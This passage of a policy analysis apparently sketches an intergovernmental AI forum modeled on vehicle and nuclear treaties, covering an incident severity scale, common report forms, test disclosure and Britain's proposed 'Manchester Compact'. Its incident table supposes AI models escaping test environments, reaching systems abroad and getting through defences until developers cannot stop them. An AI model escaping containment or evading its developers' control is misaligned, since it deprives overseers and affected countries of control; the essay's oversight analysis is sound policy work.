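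Enforcement would be the weakest part of an AI treaty modeled on nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. If an AI treaty worked the same way, the Council could punish smaller countries but not the United States or China, the two that matter most. Those two would have to rely on reciprocity, each keeping to the limits only while it believed the other did.

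Wasil and colleagues also studied the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology. Like the 1998 vehicle treaty, it works by consensus and leaves each government to apply the decisions. Members review its control lists every year, which should help it keep up with technology. But Russia is a member, and since 2022 Western governments have increasingly adopted new controls outside the arrangement because they could not get them agreed inside it. In June 2026 Russia let the driverless-vehicle rules pass by consensus, probably because they placed little burden on it. Consensus suits a forum that sets reporting formats much better than one that sets limits.

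### A sketch of an AI forum

Neither the United States nor China has proposed an AI version of WP.29, so what follows about such a forum is analysis. Of the two vehicle treaties, the 1998 Agreement looks like the better template because countries vote by consensus and need only act on a text or explain why they haven't. Under a similar agreement for AI, no country would have to accept another's approval of an AI model.

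The forum's members would be officials from the bodies likely to apply its texts. The United States might send officials from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models, and China might send officials from its industry ministry and internet regulator. Developers could attend and submit papers but not vote.

American and Chinese experts already work in a joint committee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, which published a standard for AI management systems in 2023. But the committee's members are national standards bodies, and companies can ignore its standards unless a law or a customer requires them. A forum of governments would add a duty for its members to act on what they agree or explain why they haven't.

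It could begin with shared terms, since the two governments don't yet use the same name for the technology. "Incident" is the most urgent one, because the alert channel depends on it. Nuclear regulators have had a common scale for accidents since 1990, running from 1 to 7, and the International Atomic Energy Agency asks countries to report events rated 2 or higher within 24 hours. An AI scale might look like this:

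| Level | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model leaves its test environment but affects nobody outside | Include it in a yearly summary |
| 2 | It affects outsiders in the same country | Send a report within days |
| 3 | It affects systems in another country | Alert that country within hours |
| 4 | The effects abroad continue and the developer can't stop them | Alert at once, with the data needed to block the model |

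The Hugging Face break-in would probably be at least level 2. The yearly summary at level 1 would be the hardest part to agree on, because it would reveal mistakes that no foreign government could have discovered. The forum could start with levels 3 and 4, where the affected country will often notice something anyway.

A common report form would follow from the scale. It would record when the event began, when the developer noticed it, which systems the model reached, which safeguards were on, and what stopped the event. The developer could leave out how the model got through a particular defence, or tell only the owner of that defence.

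The forum could agree on what a laboratory must disclose about how it tests a model, without choosing the test questions. The disclosure could include the number of attempts, which tools the model could use, how much computing power the testers used and whether they had trained the model to do better.

Agreeing on the structure of a safety case would probably take longest. The forum could take the outline of claims, arguments and evidence from the vehicle rules and add a list of questions that developers must answer in every AI safety case. One question might be whether the argument depends on the model being unable to do something and, if so, how soon the developer will check that this is still true.

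Such a forum could not limit how much computing a developer uses for training or how soon it releases a model. Each country could gain by breaking these limits while the other kept them, and a standards office has no authority to search a data centre or give orders to an army. Under a consensus rule, whichever country expected the limits to end its lead would block them.

### Washington's objections and the Manchester Compact

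American opposition to regulation does not necessarily rule out such a forum. The United States voted for the driverless-vehicle text without promising to write it into American law, and it could support an incident-report form on the same terms. The form might still matter, because American states that already require incident reports could adopt it. But a government that opposes robust regulation will resist any text that looks like a step towards licensing models, so the forum would have to start with modest aims.

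Britain has proposed a broader political agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

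The United States and China both belong to the G20, and Xi has used similar language about human control, so agreement on a general text is plausible. But such a text may change little. The G20, including both countries, endorsed non-binding principles for human-centred AI in 2019. A second set would add more if it came with a work programme, like the table of tasks that accompanied the safety principles in the 2019 framework for automated vehicles. For example, the Compact's promise to disclose incidents could come with an instruction to experts to produce a severity scale within a year.

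Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September. Critics could fairly object that Britain is asking other governments for independent checks before it has put its own into law.

### Whether a forum would be too slow

The vehicle rules took seven years to go from framework to vote, or about ten counting from the first working group. AI developers release new models every few months, so a forum that worked at the vehicle regulators' pace would publish its first tests long after they had stopped being difficult for current models.

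Governments can agree quickly when the text is simple and the need is obvious. They adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a country to tell others about an accident that might affect them, including when and where it happened and what occurred. China and the United States both joined. An AI incident form is about as simple, but the nuclear negotiators had just seen radioactive fallout cross their borders, and AI has had no comparable disaster.

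A forum can also choose subjects that will stay relevant as AI models change. The date on which a developer noticed an escape will still be worth recording when today's models are obsolete, but a particular hacking test may be useless within a year. The lasting requirements could go into the agreed text and the rest into guidance that experts revise without a vote. Even then, international bodies are often slow to update a list. Members of the chemical weapons treaty first changed its lists of controlled chemicals in 2019, 22 years after it took effect and a year after attackers used an unlisted nerve agent in Salisbury, England.

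The objection from speed is therefore strong against common tests and fairly weak against common forms and terms.

### Whether technical talks would replace harder commitments

A more serious worry is that leaders would point to a technical forum as proof that they were dealing with AI, and then do nothing about training limits or military use. Experts could spend years on definitions while companies built the systems people fear most. The September summit gives this worry some support, since both governments could announce a dialogue and a channel without restricting anyone.

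The history of nuclear testing supports both sides. In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientists to study how countries could detect underground nuclear explosions by sharing seismic data. Experts from both Cold War blocs took part and ran several worldwide trials. When governments finally negotiated a complete nuclear test ban in the 1990s, they already had much of the design for a monitoring system, which would otherwise have taken years to develop.

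The scientists' work made a test ban easier to check, but it couldn't make governments want one. Governments carried out hundreds of nuclear tests during those two decades, and the treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China signed it in 1996 but never ratified it.

There is little evidence that the scientists delayed the ban, since the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to keep testing anyway. The same may be true of AI. If neither government will currently accept limits on training, a forum on incident reports doesn't replace an agreement they would otherwise have reached. It could do so later, if leaders became willing to discuss limits and officials told them the forum was already dealing with the subject. Officials would find that excuse harder to use if training limits and military AI stayed on the agenda of the leaders' own dialogue and outside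 the forum's mandate.
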